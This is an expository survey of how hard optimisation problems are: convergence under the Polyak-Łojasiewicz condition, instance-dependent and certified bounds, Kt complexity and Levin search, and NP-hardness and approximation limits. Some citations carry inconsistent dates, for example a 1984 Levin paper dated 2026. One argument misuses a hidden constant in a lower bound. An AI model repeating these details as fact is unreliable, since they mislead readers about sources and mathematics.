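Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, give a short proof. A step of gradient descent lowers the value by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2β, which by the condition is at least μ/β times the remaining gap. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − μ/β)^k times its initial size. This gives the same κ × ln(1/ε) guarantee as for strongly convex functions, with κ = β/μ, without assuming convexity.

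The condition allows a function to have many global minima. Fitting a straight line or plane to data by least squares satisfies it even when infinitely many choices of coefficients fit equally well. The function x² + 3 sin²(x) satisfies it with μ = 1/32, although its graph curves upward in some places and downward in others. The condition also allows descent steps that lead away from the minimum. *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2026) describes a "toilet flush" function on which this can happen, although gradient descent still converges quickly.

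Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani (2022) prove in *Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization* that, for a smooth function, this condition is also necessary for gradient descent with fixed steps to shrink the gap at a constant rate.

Momentum can't be relied on under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. *On the Lower Bound of Minimizing Polyak-Łojasiewicz Functions* (Yue, Fang and Lin, 2022) proves that on some functions that satisfy the condition, every method that uses only values and gradients needs on the order of κ × log(1/ε) gradients. This bound is uninformative for κ = 10,000, because *Acceleration for Polyak-Łojasiewicz Functions with a Gradient Aiming Condition* (2026) shows that it contains a hidden constant of about a million. Without the constant, the formula gives about 138,000 gradients, compared with 1,400 for Nesterov's method,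 but dividing by the constant leaves less than one. The same paper shows that momentum can help if the gradients also point roughly away from the nearest minimum.

The main practical problem is checking the condition. Karimi and colleagues know of no simple test, and the sum of two functions that satisfy it may not. One sampled setting with a zero gradient and a value above the minimum is enough to refute the condition, but samples can't establish it for the whole space. Typical deep neural networks fail the condition because they have stationary points that aren't optimal.

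Even when the condition holds, gradient descent can need far fewer steps than the guarantee allows. For x² + 3 sin²(x), β is 8, so κ is 256, and the guarantee is that reducing the gap to a millionth of its initial value takes at most about 3,500 steps. Starting from x = 3, gradient descent takes nine steps.

### The hardest alternative to one convex function

A measure of how hard a single function is to optimise has to exclude the program that prints the right answer. Zhu, Chatterjee and colleagues (*Local Minimax Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, 2016) do this by requiring the method to also work on a second function.

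In their model, an optimiser receives T noisy gradients, each with a random error of standard deviation σ. To measure the difficulty of a convex function f, they choose another convex function g and let someone design a method specifically for this pair. The method doesn't know which of the two it is facing. Its error is its distance from the nearest minimum, and its score is the larger of its average errors on f and g. The difficulty of f is the best possible score when g is the alternative that makes that score worst:

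R_T(f) = sup over g of ( inf over A of max( E[error of A on f], E[error of A on g] ) )

The program that prints f's minimum does badly on this measure, because it fails when the function is g. The hardest alternative has nearly the same slopes as f everywhere, but its minimum is far from f's.

In one dimension, R_T(f) is easy to estimate. The average of T noisy slopes typically has an error of about σ/√T, so an optimiser can't reliably tell whether a slope smaller than this is positive or negative. Zhu and colleagues prove that the difficulty of f is proportional to the width of the region where its slope is smaller than σ/√T, measured from the minimum towards the flatter side.

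With σ = 1 and T = 10,000, the threshold is 0.01. The function x²/2 has slope x, so the uncertain region extends 0.01 from the minimum. For x⁴/4 the slope is x³, so the region extends about 0.215. Locating the minimum of x⁴/4 to within 0.01 would take about 10^12 gradients instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The difference is much smaller if only the function's value matters, since at a distance of 0.215 the value of x⁴/4 is only about 0.0005 above its minimum.

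A method can beat this benchmark on f only if it does worse on a slightly tilted copy of f. Zhu and colleagues also describe a binary search for one-dimensional functions that comes within a logarithmic factor of the benchmark and needs no prior information about f. It queries the midpoint of an interval many times, averages the slopes, and keeps the half that should contain the minimum.

### Finding a maximum and certifying it

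Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, measure the difficulty of individual functions, which need not be convex. The optimiser receives exact function values and a limit L on the function's steepness. After each evaluation, it outputs a setting and an upper bound on how far that setting's value is below the maximum. This bound, the *certificate*, must hold for every function that matches the observed values and is no steeper than L. The difficulty is the number of evaluations needed to bring the certificate down to ε or less.

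For a function f of d variables, the best possible number of evaluations is nearly proportional to

∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)^d

where the integral covers the whole search space. The reason is that low values eliminate large regions. If L is 1 and a setting's value is 0.5 below the maximum, no setting within a distance of 0.5 can exceed the maximum. Near the top, an evaluation eliminates only a region with a radius of about ε. The volume that an evaluation eliminates is therefore proportional to (max f − f(x) + ε)^d, and the integral adds up how many such regions it takes to cover the space.

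Three functions on the interval from −1 to 1, each with ε = 0.001, show how much the shape matters:

- For the sharp peak 1 − |x|, the integral is 2 ln(1,001), or about 14.
- For the rounded peak 1 − x², it is (2/√0.001) × arctan(1/√0.001), or about 97.
- For a flat function, it is 2/0.001, or 2,000.

The first evaluation of the flat function finds a maximum, because every setting is one. But the flat function is the hardest to certify, because a narrow bump could be hidden between any two evaluations. If the steepness limit is 2, each evaluation rules out a bump higher than 0.001 only within 0.0005 on either side. This covers 0.001 of an interval of length 2, so certification takes exactly 2,000 evaluations.

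The difference grows with the number of dials. With ten dials from −1 to 1, the integral is about 10^33 for a flat function. It is about 42,000 for a sharp peak whose value falls by an amount equal to the distance from its centre, again measured on the dial that differs most. So the number of dials alone doesn't determine how hard a Lipschitz function is to certify.

An optimiser can benefit from the function's shape without being given that shape. Bachoc and colleagues analyse an algorithm that divides the space into cells and calculates the highest value the function could take in each cell, given L. It repeatedly splits the cell where this value is highest and evaluates the function at the centres of the new cells. The number of evaluations is at most a constant times the integral, and the computing time grows only slightly faster than the number of evaluations.

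The matching lower bound requires L to be greater than the function's true steepness, and it becomes weaker as the two get closer. Suppose the function is 1 − |x| on [−1, 1], and the optimiser knows that its steepness is at most 1. Evaluations at −1, 0 and 1 return 0, 1 and 0. No function within that limit can be 0 at both ends and rise above 1 between them, so these three evaluations are enough to certify the maximum exactly. In practice, people rarely know the exact steepness. If they set L too low, the certificate may be false, and if they set it too high, they need extra evaluations.

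The integral also depends on the function's maximum and its values everywhere else. Someone with the function's formula can calculate the integral in advance, but with a black box they would have to estimate it from the evaluations made so far.

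## Measuring difficulty when the formula is known

An optimiser that can read a function's formula can simplify it, differentiate it or prove things about it, so counting evaluations doesn't measure its work. Counting the steps of the fastest program for a single function fails too, since that program just prints the best input. In 2014, Alpcan and colleagues proposed requiring a proof along with the answer and counting the program's length as well as its running time.

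### Answers with certificates

In their definition, a problem consists of a formula f, a list of constraints c that defines the search space, and a precision ε. The formula must be Lipschitz, meaning that its steepness has a limit. A program must output a point where f is within δ of its maximum, along with a *certificate*, a proof that a computer can check quickly. Here δ is the most that f can change over a distance of ε. Checking an n-bit certificate may take at most d × n^q steps, where d and q are fixed.

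The difficulty of the problem is

D(f, c, ε) = min over p of ( ℓ(p) + log2 t(p) )

Here p is any program that reads the problem and outputs a good enough input with a valid certificate, ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits, and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. Adding one bit to the program adds as much to the score as doubling the running time. A 500-bit program that takes a million steps scores about 520 bits, and so does a 510-bit program that takes a thousand.

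The paper's example is to maximise 3x² + x for x between −1 and 1, with ε = 0.001. The slope reaches 7 at x = 1, so δ is about 0.007. The maximum is 4, so any input with a value of at least 3.993 is acceptable.

Calculus gives a short certificate. The maximum must be either at an end of the interval or where the derivative, 6x + 1, is zero, which happens only at x = −1/6. The function's value is 2 at x = −1, −1/12 at x = −1/6, and 4 at x = 1, so the maximum is at x = 1. Alpcan and colleagues set out this argument in ten lines.

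The program "print 1" also outputs the right answer, but it doesn't count as a solution, because the 1 alone gives no reason to believe that every other input is worse. A program may print the ten-line proof along with the 1, but the proof then counts towards the program's length.

Exhaustive search can optimise the function without calculus. A program can divide the interval into 2,000 cells of length 0.001, evaluate one point in each, and print the best point with a list of 2,000 comparisons as the certificate. Its running time is proportional to the number of cells, and log2(2,000) is about 11, so the difficulty is at most 11 bits plus a constant that covers the program's length and the number of steps per point.

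### Three upper bounds and a lower bound

Any program that solves a problem gives an upper bound on the problem's difficulty. Alpcan and colleagues derive an upper bound from each of three kinds of program.

The first is exhaustive search. If the grid has N points and takes C steps to construct, then

D ≤ k + log2(N + C)

for some constant k. Ten variables with 2,000 grid points each contribute about 110 bits. The paper uses the same k for every problem, but this can't be quite right, because a longer formula takes longer to evaluate. If an evaluation takes T steps, the bound needs about log2 T more bits.

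The second program contains the finished solution and prints it:

D ≤ k + ℓ(answer and certificate)

Printing the solution also takes time, which adds roughly the logarithm of its length. A problem with a short proof is therefore never very difficult by this measure, even if nobody has found the proof.

The third program uses a general method for a class of problems. Suppose someone has proved that a method p finds the maximum of every problem in the class, and let s be that proof. A program can show that the problem at hand belongs to the class, run p on it, and build a certificate from s and a record of p's steps. This gives

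D ≤ 2ℓ(s) + log2 t(p) + k + C

where C is now the cost of showing that the problem belongs to the class. The proof counts twice because the program has to contain it and also print it, though printing adds much less than this to the logarithm of the time. Within one class, only the running time and C vary from problem to problem. For a problem of size 1,000, a method that takes n³ steps contributes 30 bits, and one that takes 2^n steps contributes 1,000. The usual measures for classes therefore carry over to single problems as upper bounds.

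The lower bound comes from the time it takes to check a certificate. A checker has to read the whole formula and every constraint, since the last constraint might rule out the proposed answer. If the problem is L bits long, checking therefore takes at least L steps. But checking a certificate of n bits takes at most d × n^q steps, so n must be at least (L/d)^(1/q). A program needs at least that many steps to print the certificate, and so

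D ≥ (1/q) × log2(L/d)

The bound applies to every problem in which some grid points are not good enough, but it is very weak. With d = 1 and q = 2, a formula a million bits long has a difficulty of at least 10 bits. The example above takes roughly 150 bits to write down, which gives a lower bound of less than four bits.

### Knowledge written down or searched for

Adding the length of a program to the logarithm of its running time is justified because a program can either contain a piece of knowledge about the answer or find it by searching, and both options increase the sum by about the same amount.

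Suppose ten switches control a panel of lamps, and only one setting darkens every lamp. Anyone with the wiring list can confirm that a setting works, so the setting needs no separate proof. A program that contains the setting uses ten bits to store it and takes hardly any time. A program that tries all 1,024 settings doesn't store the answer, but the search adds log2(1,024) = 10 bits. If the program stores the positions of three switches and searches the 128 settings of the other seven, the total is again 3 + 7 = 10 bits.

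Alpcan and colleagues make the same argument about grid search, but it works less well there. The certificate has a line for every grid point. A program that already contains the best point still has to print every line, so it saves little time.

The second version of the argument avoids this difficulty by treating the answer and its certificate as a single string of m bits. Printing the string from memory takes m bits plus a constant. A short program can instead go through all strings in order of length and check each one. It reaches the right string after fewer than 2^(m+1) checks, which adds at most m + 1 + log2 d + q × log2 m bits. For m = 3,000, d = 1 and q = 2, searching takes about 24 bits more than printing.

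The exchange is even only for a typical answer. If the right setting is "all switches off", a program can generate it from a short instruction, however many switches there are. An optimiser can exploit this by trying simple answers first.

### Kt complexity and Levin search

Alpcan and colleagues point out that their measure is a version of *Kt complexity*, which Leonid Levin had defined decades earlier. Kt(x|y) is the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log2 t(p) over all programs p that output x when given y. The difficulty of an optimisation problem is Kt(solution | problem).

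Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable because a short program that is still running might eventually output x. Kt also counts running time, so once someone has found a program that scores 50 bits, they can dismiss any program that has run for more than 2^50 steps.

Levin (2026) states in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first published in 1984, that trying candidates in order of increasing Kt solves any search problem as fast as possible, within a constant factor. Hutter (2007) explains the idea in *Algorithmic Information Theory* with two methods. If we don't know which is faster, alternating between them takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. *Levin search* alternates among all programs and gives shorter ones more time.

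Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, sets out a version that works in rounds:

- The first round has a total budget of two steps, and each later round has twice the budget of the one before.
- In a round with a budget of B steps, every program of length ℓ runs for B/2^ℓ steps. If B is 1,024, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one.
- Whenever a program outputs something, the search checks whether it is a valid solution, and stops if it is.

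The programs form a prefix code, so their shares of the budget B add up to no more than B. Suppose a program of length ℓ solves the problem in t steps, including the check. It succeeds as soon as B reaches 2^ℓ × t, and because the budgets double, the budget in that round is less than twice this amount. The earlier budgets add up to less than the last one, so the whole search takes fewer than 2^(ℓ+2) × t steps. Chedid gives half this figure, which is right if the budget exactly matches the time the program needs.

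Levin search takes time of order 2^Kt, apart from the time for checking, because 2^ℓ × t equals 2^(ℓ + log2 t). The measure of Alpcan and colleagues can therefore be read as the logarithm of the time Levin search would take. At a billion steps per second, a problem with a difficulty of 60 bits would take about 37 years, give or take a small factor.

Levin search is guaranteed to be as fast as possible within a constant factor, but the constant is about 2^ℓ, which limits the guarantee's usefulness. If a 20-bit program solves a problem in a thousand steps, Levin search needs at most about four seconds. If the program has 100 bits, about the length of twelve characters of text, it could need up to about 10^17 years.

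*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) shows how large a constant factor can be. One cruder method lists all programs, gives the first program every second step, the second program every second step of those that remain, and so on. The hundredth program gets one step in 2^100. This method is also optimal within a constant factor, because Levin search is one of the programs on the list.

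Levin search also needs a fast way to check answers. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), which uses the search to define the difficulty of tasks, notes this assumption and adapts the procedure to tasks where a program's number of steps can vary between runs. Hutter removes the need for checking by searching through proofs that a program is correct and fast. The resulting algorithm takes at most five times the best provable time bound, plus further terms. One of these depends on the length of the proof and exceeds 10^300 steps for a proof of 1,000 bits.

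Ray Solomonoff suggested in 1985 that the search should reuse earlier solutions, as Chedid recounts. If a program can call a stored solution by a short name, it needs far fewer bits, and each bit saved halves the search. According to Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber built the first practical versions this way. He also chose the programming language carefully and trained the search on increasingly hard problems.

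### How much the score reveals

Levin search uses no information from a failed candidate, even one that is partly correct and may be close to a solution. Silva asks how much an optimiser can gain from a score that gives partial credit, such as the number of sequence terms a candidate program reproduces. The answer depends on the coupling width κ, the largest number of fields that must all change together to improve the score, where changing only some of them has no effect. Each field has d options, and the search starts from a baseline with a poor score.

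A combination lock with five dials of eight positions illustrates the lower bound. Suppose the score changes only when all five dials have moved from their starting positions to the correct ones. Each dial has seven other positions, so there are 7^5 = 16,807 combinations. With κ dials of d positions, there are (d − 1)^κ combinations, of which some number m improve the score. The others all score the same, so in the worst case a deterministic method tries every one of them first and scores (d − 1)^κ − m + 1 candidates. By Yao's principle, even a randomised method needs on the order of (d − 1)^κ/m on average.

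Rebuilding the lock can reduce the search. If one lever moves all five dials to the right positions, the coupling width falls from five to one. But whoever installs the lever has to know the combination, which amounts to log2(16,807), or about 14 bits. Someone who knows two of the positions contributes 5.6 bits and leaves 343 combinations, or 8.4 bits of search. Silva's conservation law puts this trade into a formula:

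K(reformulation) + log2(search) ≥ (log2(d − 1)/log2 d) × K(sequence) − a term of order log N

K is Kolmogorov complexity, "search" is the worst-case number of candidates left to score, and N is the length of the sequence. When the fields are the operations in Silva's programs, d is 54 and the coefficient of K(sequence) is 0.995. With no built-in structure, the bound approaches 2^K as d grows. Levin search achieves 2^K, apart from the program's running time.

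Besides an all-or-nothing score and a single program that generates the sequence, the law requires three conditions:

- The reformulation has polynomial size and preserves the scores, the coupling and the single improving combination.
- Describing the generating program takes as many bits as picking one candidate from the search space.
- The rest of the program, meaning its control structure and its choice of registers, takes only on the order of log N bits to describe.

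The lower bound based on κ and m needs none of these conditions, but it describes the worst score function with a given coupling width, so an actual problem can be easier.

Silva's example of a hidden binary number shows that real programs can be this hard. The program starts with a number, doubles it k times, and after each doubling subtracts 0 or 1, as specified by the next field. Starting from 5 with the fields 1, 0, 1, it computes 10 − 1 = 9, then 18 − 0 = 18, then 36 − 1 = 35. In the baseline, each field makes the program subtract the running total from itself, leaving zero. With arithmetic modulo a suitable large prime, every wrong combination scores zero, so all k fields are coupled and the score gives no guidance. But someone who looks at the output can work out the fields by subtracting it from 8 × 5 = 40. The result is 5, or 101 in binary, and its digits are the fields.

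In Silva's example, where fields are coupled in groups of κ, the program also outputs the running total after each group, so the score rises each time another group is correct.

### Reading the data instead of the score

A method that uses the data can thus avoid an exponential amount of computation, but Silva shows that it fails on many sequences that do have short programs. One such method, *backward propagation*, starts from a given list of operations, works out which registers could connect them without using the score, and then tests a limited number of candidates. When a program structure leaves enough of these connections free, the method misses almost all the sequences that the structure can produce.

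A broader result assumes that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. If they do, programs of only about √N bits can quickly generate certain sequences of N bits, yet every polynomial-time method almost always fails to find even a fast program of N/2 bits. For a sequence of a million bits, a program of roughly a thousand bits would exist, but the method would almost always fail to find it or any other fast program shorter than 500,000 bits. The theorem guarantees this only for sufficiently large N.

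Silva's own system combines several methods, each with some structure built in. Silva ran it on 3,914 integer sequences and cellular automata (grids of cells that change by a fixed rule), with up to ten minutes for each. To succeed, the system had to find a program shorter than the data and predict every term of a hidden continuation. It succeeded on 2,383, or 61%. But many were duplicates, and it solved only 606 of the 2,095 distinct ones, or 29%. When Silva shuffled the terms of 201 varied sequences as a control, the system found no programs that passed.

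The system found a 74.5-bit program for the centre column of Rule 30, a cellular automaton with chaotic output. There are up to about 10^22 programs of that length. Even at a billion candidates per second, a search could test only 6 × 10^11 in ten minutes, so the built-in structure must have ruled out nearly all of them.

The run is weak evidence for the exponential bound. Every success came before the ten-minute limit, while most failures ran until the limit, and Silva argues that an exponential barrier would produce such a gap. But the gap between the slowest success and the limit was almost five minutes in one group of sequences and only 13 seconds in another. The system also tries its methods in a fixed order with separate deadlines, which affects when successes occur. The recorded times span fewer than six doublings while the program lengths span 110 bits, so, as Silva acknowledges,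 the times can't show whether each extra bit doubles the time needed.

Coupling width has two further problems as a measure of difficulty. First, it can take more computation to find than the answer itself. For 20 fields with eight options each, Silva's method can take 10^11 evaluations to check whether any five fields are coupled, while trying every way to change five fields takes about 260 million. If the score counts satisfied constraints, the formula can give an upper limit with less computation. For example, the coupling width is at most two when each constraint links only neighbouring fields in a line.

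Second, a small width doesn't guarantee an easy function. At the local maximum of a trap function, every partial change lowers the score instead of leaving it unchanged, so the strict definition gives a width of zero. Silva's relaxed definition covers this case because it requires only that partial changes don't raise the score by more than a set amount.

### What limits the use of these measures

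The difficulty defined by Alpcan and colleagues depends on the programming language, or *reference machine*, used to write the programs. As with Kolmogorov complexity, switching languages changes program lengths by at most a constant, but the constant can be large. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) gives the example of a Python interpreter written in C++, which would take millions of bits. Even a compact interpreter might take thousands. The slowdown from running programs through the interpreter adds a little more.

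Running time contributes far fewer bits than this. A computer that had made a billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10^26 steps, which adds only 88 bits. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) similarly argues that the constant is too coarse to reveal the difference between Kolmogorov and Levin complexity on the time scale of the universe. A ranking of two problems holds in every language only if their difficulties differ by more than these constants.

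Even within a single language, the constants dominate the score on small problems. Suppose a program for Gaussian elimination takes 2,000 bits. It solves a lamp puzzle with 100 switches in about a million steps, which brings the total to 2,020 bits, but printing the right setting takes only 100 bits plus a small constant. The measure therefore can't distinguish this easy puzzle from a hard one of the same size. With 10,000 switches, elimination scores 2,040 bits and printing a typical setting scores 10,000, so the fast method gives the lower score.

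The choice of proof system matters too, and Alpcan and colleagues do not specify one. Their ten-line certificate relies on the theorem that a maximum must lie at an end of the interval or where the derivative is zero. In a system without that theorem, the certificate would have to include a proof of it.

Requiring a certificate can also make a problem appear harder than it is for someone who only wants a good answer. For the 81,998 Korean bars, Keld Helsgaun found the shortest tour in about a day, but proving that no tour was shorter took 44 years of processor time. At a billion steps per second, that is 46 bits for the tour and 60 for the proof.

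A more basic problem is how the score weighs program length against running time. Suppose that, for a function of ten variables, a program for exhaustive search has 1,000 bits and one that uses calculus has 3,000. The search has to cover about 10^33 grid points, which adds 110 bits to its score and would take 30 quadrillion years at a billion points per second. The calculus program might finish in a microsecond, but its score is at least 3,000 bits, compared with 1,110 for the exhaustive search. This weighting makes sense for an optimiser that starts with nothing and has to find its programs by blind search, but makes little sense for someone who already has a calculus package installed. Treating the installed software as part of the input, so that a program can call it with a short command, would bring the score closer to the difficulty that person faces.

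Alpcan and colleagues list further gaps in their measure. It counts steps on a single machine, so it doesn't account for parallel computing. A thousand processors can solve some problems up to a thousand times faster, equivalent to ten bits, but hardly help with others. The measure also doesn't cover noise or solvers that accept some risk of error, which they leave to future work.

They know of no practical way to compute the measure either. In principle, one could run all programs in parallel until none of those still running could improve on the best score, but this requires solving the problem first. In practice, an assessor can write a solver, add its length to the logarithm of its running time, and report the total as an upper bound. A large total may only mean that the solver is poor, and the general lower bound is too weak to rule this out.

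## Using results from computational complexity, and how far to trust them

Nobody can calculate the difficulty of a single open-box function in practice, but an assessor can often find out how hard its class is. Computational complexity theory studies how the number of computing steps must grow with a problem's size, and its central results concern yes-no questions. *P* is the set of questions that some method answers in polynomial time. *NP* is the set in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The question "Is there a tour of these cities shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" is in NP, because the tour is the proof. Every question in P is also in NP. The P versus NP problem is whether the two sets are the same.

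Yes-no questions are enough to find a maximum. Suppose a machine has 100 switches and its output is a whole number between 0 and a million. An optimiser can find the highest output by bisection, using twenty questions of the form "Does any setting give at least v?" It can then find a setting that reaches that output with a hundred more questions, fixing one more switch each time and asking whether the output is still attainable. If P equals NP, an optimiser could therefore maximise any function of this kind in polynomial time, as long as a computer can evaluate the function in polynomial time.

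For a "no" answer, however, nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that no shorter tour exists, and most theorists think there isn't one. If they are right, the certificates that Alpcan and colleagues require grow faster than any polynomial for some classes of functions.

The best-known problem in NP is *SAT*, which asks whether some setting of on/off variables satisfies a logical formula. The lamp panel becomes a version of SAT called 3-SAT if each lamp goes dark when *at least one* of its three switches is in a stated position. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed how to translate any problem in NP into SAT in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP, which makes SAT *NP-hard*. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow says in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*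 (2026) that tens of thousands of problems are now known to be equivalent to SAT.

### Proving a problem hard

To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, one translates a problem already known to be NP-hard into it. For example, the *independent set* problem is to choose as many points as possible in a network without choosing two that are linked. Take a panel with three switches and two lamps:

- Lamp 1 goes dark if A is on, B is on or C is on.
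- Lamp 2 goes dark if A is off, B is off or C is on.

We draw one point for each of these six conditions. We link the three points of each lamp to one another, so an independent set can include only one of them. Then we link any two points that contradict each other, here "A on" with "A off" and "B on" with "B off".

An independent set of two points now picks one condition for each lamp, with no contradictions. For example, "A on" for lamp 1 and "B off" for lamp 2 form such a set, and turning A on and B off darkens both lamps. Conversely, any setting that darkens both lamps satisfies at least one condition for each, and the points for two such conditions, one per lamp, can't be linked.

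With m lamps, the network has 3m points, and it has an independent set of m points exactly when some setting darkens every lamp. Drawing the network takes polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for finding the largest independent set would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, so the problem is NP-hard.

People sometimes do the translation backwards, writing the function as a SAT formula. This proves only that the function is no harder than SAT, and even simple addition can be written that way. A hardness proof for a broad class also doesn't show that the narrower class an assessor may face is hard. Finding the largest independent set is NP-hard in general networks, but if the points form a ring, choosing every second one is enough.

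NP-hardness also doesn't determine how hard any particular function is to optimise. It concerns the hardest functions in a class as problem size grows, and solvers routinely handle some very large travelling salesman problems and SAT formulas. Fortnow adds that if P equals NP, the algorithm could still be too slow to use, and if P differs from NP, existing solvers could still work well on the problems people care about.

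### Settling for a good answer

Relaxing the target sometimes makes an NP-hard problem easy. *MAX-3SAT* is the task of darkening as many lamps as possible, where each lamp depends on three different switches and stays lit only if all three are in the wrong position. If the switches are set at random, each lamp has a 1/8 probability of staying lit, so 875 of 1,000 lamps go dark on average. A program can guarantee at least that many by setting the switches one at a time. For each switch, it calculates the expected number of dark lamps with the switch on and off, assuming the remaining switches are random, and keeps the better option. The expected number starts at 875 and never falls.

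In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fixed share is NP-hard, even when some setting darkens every lamp. His proof translates a yes-no question from NP into a panel where some setting darkens all the lamps if the answer is "yes", but no setting darkens more than, say, 87.55% if it is "no". A method that guaranteed 87.6% on every fully solvable panel would reach that share exactly when the answer is "yes", so running it would answer the question.

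In 3-XORSAT, each equation specifies whether the sum of three binary variables is odd or even. If some assignment satisfies every equation, Gaussian elimination finds it quickly, but a few contradictory equations are enough to make this method fail. If the best assignment satisfies only 99% of the equations, Håstad's results make it NP-hard to guarantee satisfying even 51%, and a random assignment already satisfies 50% on average.

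Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the same thing happens with equations of the form x − y = b, where the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. If all the equations can hold at once, one can find a solution by choosing a value for one variable and following the equations to the others. According to Khot's *Unique Games Conjecture*, if only 99% can hold, it is NP-hard to satisfy even 1%. An OpenAI model proved the conjecture in October 2026. *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), reproduces an outline by Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She identifies the main innovation as a new way of encoding answers, called "Hadamard with a noise test".

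The proof settles how well fast methods can approximate many other problems. One is vertex cover, which asks for the fewest points that include at least one end of every link. A simple method repeatedly picks a link with no chosen end and chooses both its ends. The picked links never share an end, and any cover needs at least one end of each, so the result is at most twice the smallest possible size. Khot and Oded Regev had shown that guaranteeing a factor of 1.99 is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, and the proof removes that condition.

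| Problem | What a fast method can guarantee | What is NP-hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a knapsack with the most valuable items | Within 1% of the best, or any other fixed percentage | The exact best |
| MAX-3SAT | 87.5% of the lamps | 87.6% |
| Vertex cover | Twice the smallest size | 1.99 times |
| Shortest tour, where no detour is a short cut | Just under 1.5 times the shortest | 1.008 times |
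| Independent set in any network | Almost nothing | 1% of the largest |

Nobody knows the answer for the wide range between the two limits for tours. The factor of 1.5 dates from 1976, and some researchers thought it was the best possible. In 2020 Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan lowered it by 10^(−36), which has no practical value but proves that 1.5 isn't the limit. Computational Complexity reports that Klein expects the true limit to be 4/3.

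Some problems stay hard even when a very rough approximation would be enough. The *closest vector problem* is to find the point of a regular grid in many dimensions nearest to a given location. According to Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, an internal OpenAI model proved in 2026 that an approximation is hard to find even if the allowed error factor grows as a power of the problem's size.

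### Settling for a local maximum

A local maximum always exists when there are finitely many settings, because improvements can't continue forever, but finding one can take a long time. If a panel has 1,000 lamps that count equally, and each flip of a switch must increase the number of dark lamps, the search reaches a local maximum after at most 1,000 flips. If the lamps have weights such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, and each flip must increase the total weight of the dark lamps, the number of flips can grow exponentially with the number of lamps.

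In 1988 Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis defined the class *PLS* for such problems. A problem belongs to PLS if a computer can, in polynomial time, evaluate any setting and either find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. The weighted lamp puzzle is among the hardest problems in PLS, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in the class. Such a method could use the wiring list to find a local maximum without climbing to it. Droste and colleagues' proof about long paths rules out short cuts for black boxes, but nobody has ruled them out when the optimiser can read the formula.

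For functions with dials, the comparable target is a point where gradient descent would stop, because the slope is nearly zero or leads out of the allowed range. In *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2021), Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani determined how hard such a point is to find by proving that the problems solvable by gradient descent on a bounded domain are exactly those that belong to both PLS and another class, *PPAD*.

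PPAD is a class of problems that can be illustrated by a building with one-way corridors. Each room has at most one corridor in and one out, and the entrance hall has a corridor out but none in. The route from the hall must end somewhere, and the task is to find a dead end. The building may have exponentially many rooms, but a short program computes the corridors for any given room. Finding a Nash equilibrium, where no player in a game gains by changing strategy alone, is one of the hardest problems in PPAD.

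The result of Fearnley and colleagues holds even for functions of only two variables. It is compatible with the guarantee that gradient descent needs at most 2βΔ/ε² steps, because complexity theorists measure size by the number of digits of accuracy required. With β = Δ = 1, the guarantee is 20,000 steps for ε = 0.01, but 2 × 10^20 for ε = 10^(−10). Each additional digit multiplies the limit by 100, so complexity theorists class this growth as exponential. The theorem has little practical importance for someone who needs only two digits on a function with β and Δ this small.

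These problems always have a solution, so they also can't be NP-hard unless every "no" answer to an NP problem has a short proof. Arguments that they are hard therefore rely on separate conjectures that are stronger than P ≠ NP. The problems are easy if P = NP and could be easy even otherwise.

### Typical functions and the overlap gap

Worst-case results may depend on functions that hardly ever occur, so researchers also study random ones. One example is the search for a large independent set, a set of points with no links between them, in a network of a million points with an average of 1,000 random links each. A greedy method goes through the points in any order and adds each one that has no link to a point already chosen. Once it has chosen about 6,900, it can add only about one in a thousand of the points it has yet to consider, so the set almost stops growing. The largest independent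 set has about 10,600 points, according to a formula that Alan Frieze proved in 1990.

Greedy search thus reaches about 65% of the best size here. This share falls towards one half as the average number of links grows, but so slowly that it would still be 56% with a trillion links per point. No known fast method does better in the limit.

The *overlap gap property* gives a possible reason. David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan showed in 2014 that in sparse random networks with many links per point, two independent sets above about 85% of the maximum size share either a large part of their points or a small part, with nothing in between. The near-best sets therefore fall into clusters separated by a gap. An algorithm is *stable* if a small change to the network changes only a small part of its output. The gap defeats stable algorithms as follows:

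- Run the algorithm on one network, then replace the links a few at a time until the network is entirely new, running the algorithm after each change.
- Each output differs only slightly from the previous one, because the algorithm is stable.
- The first output overlaps completely with itself. The last overlaps little with the first, because near-best sets in two unrelated networks share few points.
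- At some stage the overlap must therefore have an intermediate value. But Gamarnik and Sudan's gap also holds between networks along the way, so near-best sets can't have that overlap. At least one output was not near-best.

Mustazee Rahman and Bálint Virág later lowered the limit from 85% to 50% by comparing many sets at once, and Alexander Wein extended the 50% limit to algorithms that compute their output with low-degree polynomials. In 2025 Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Warnke proved the same limit for a broad class of methods that decide on points one at a time, as the greedy method does.

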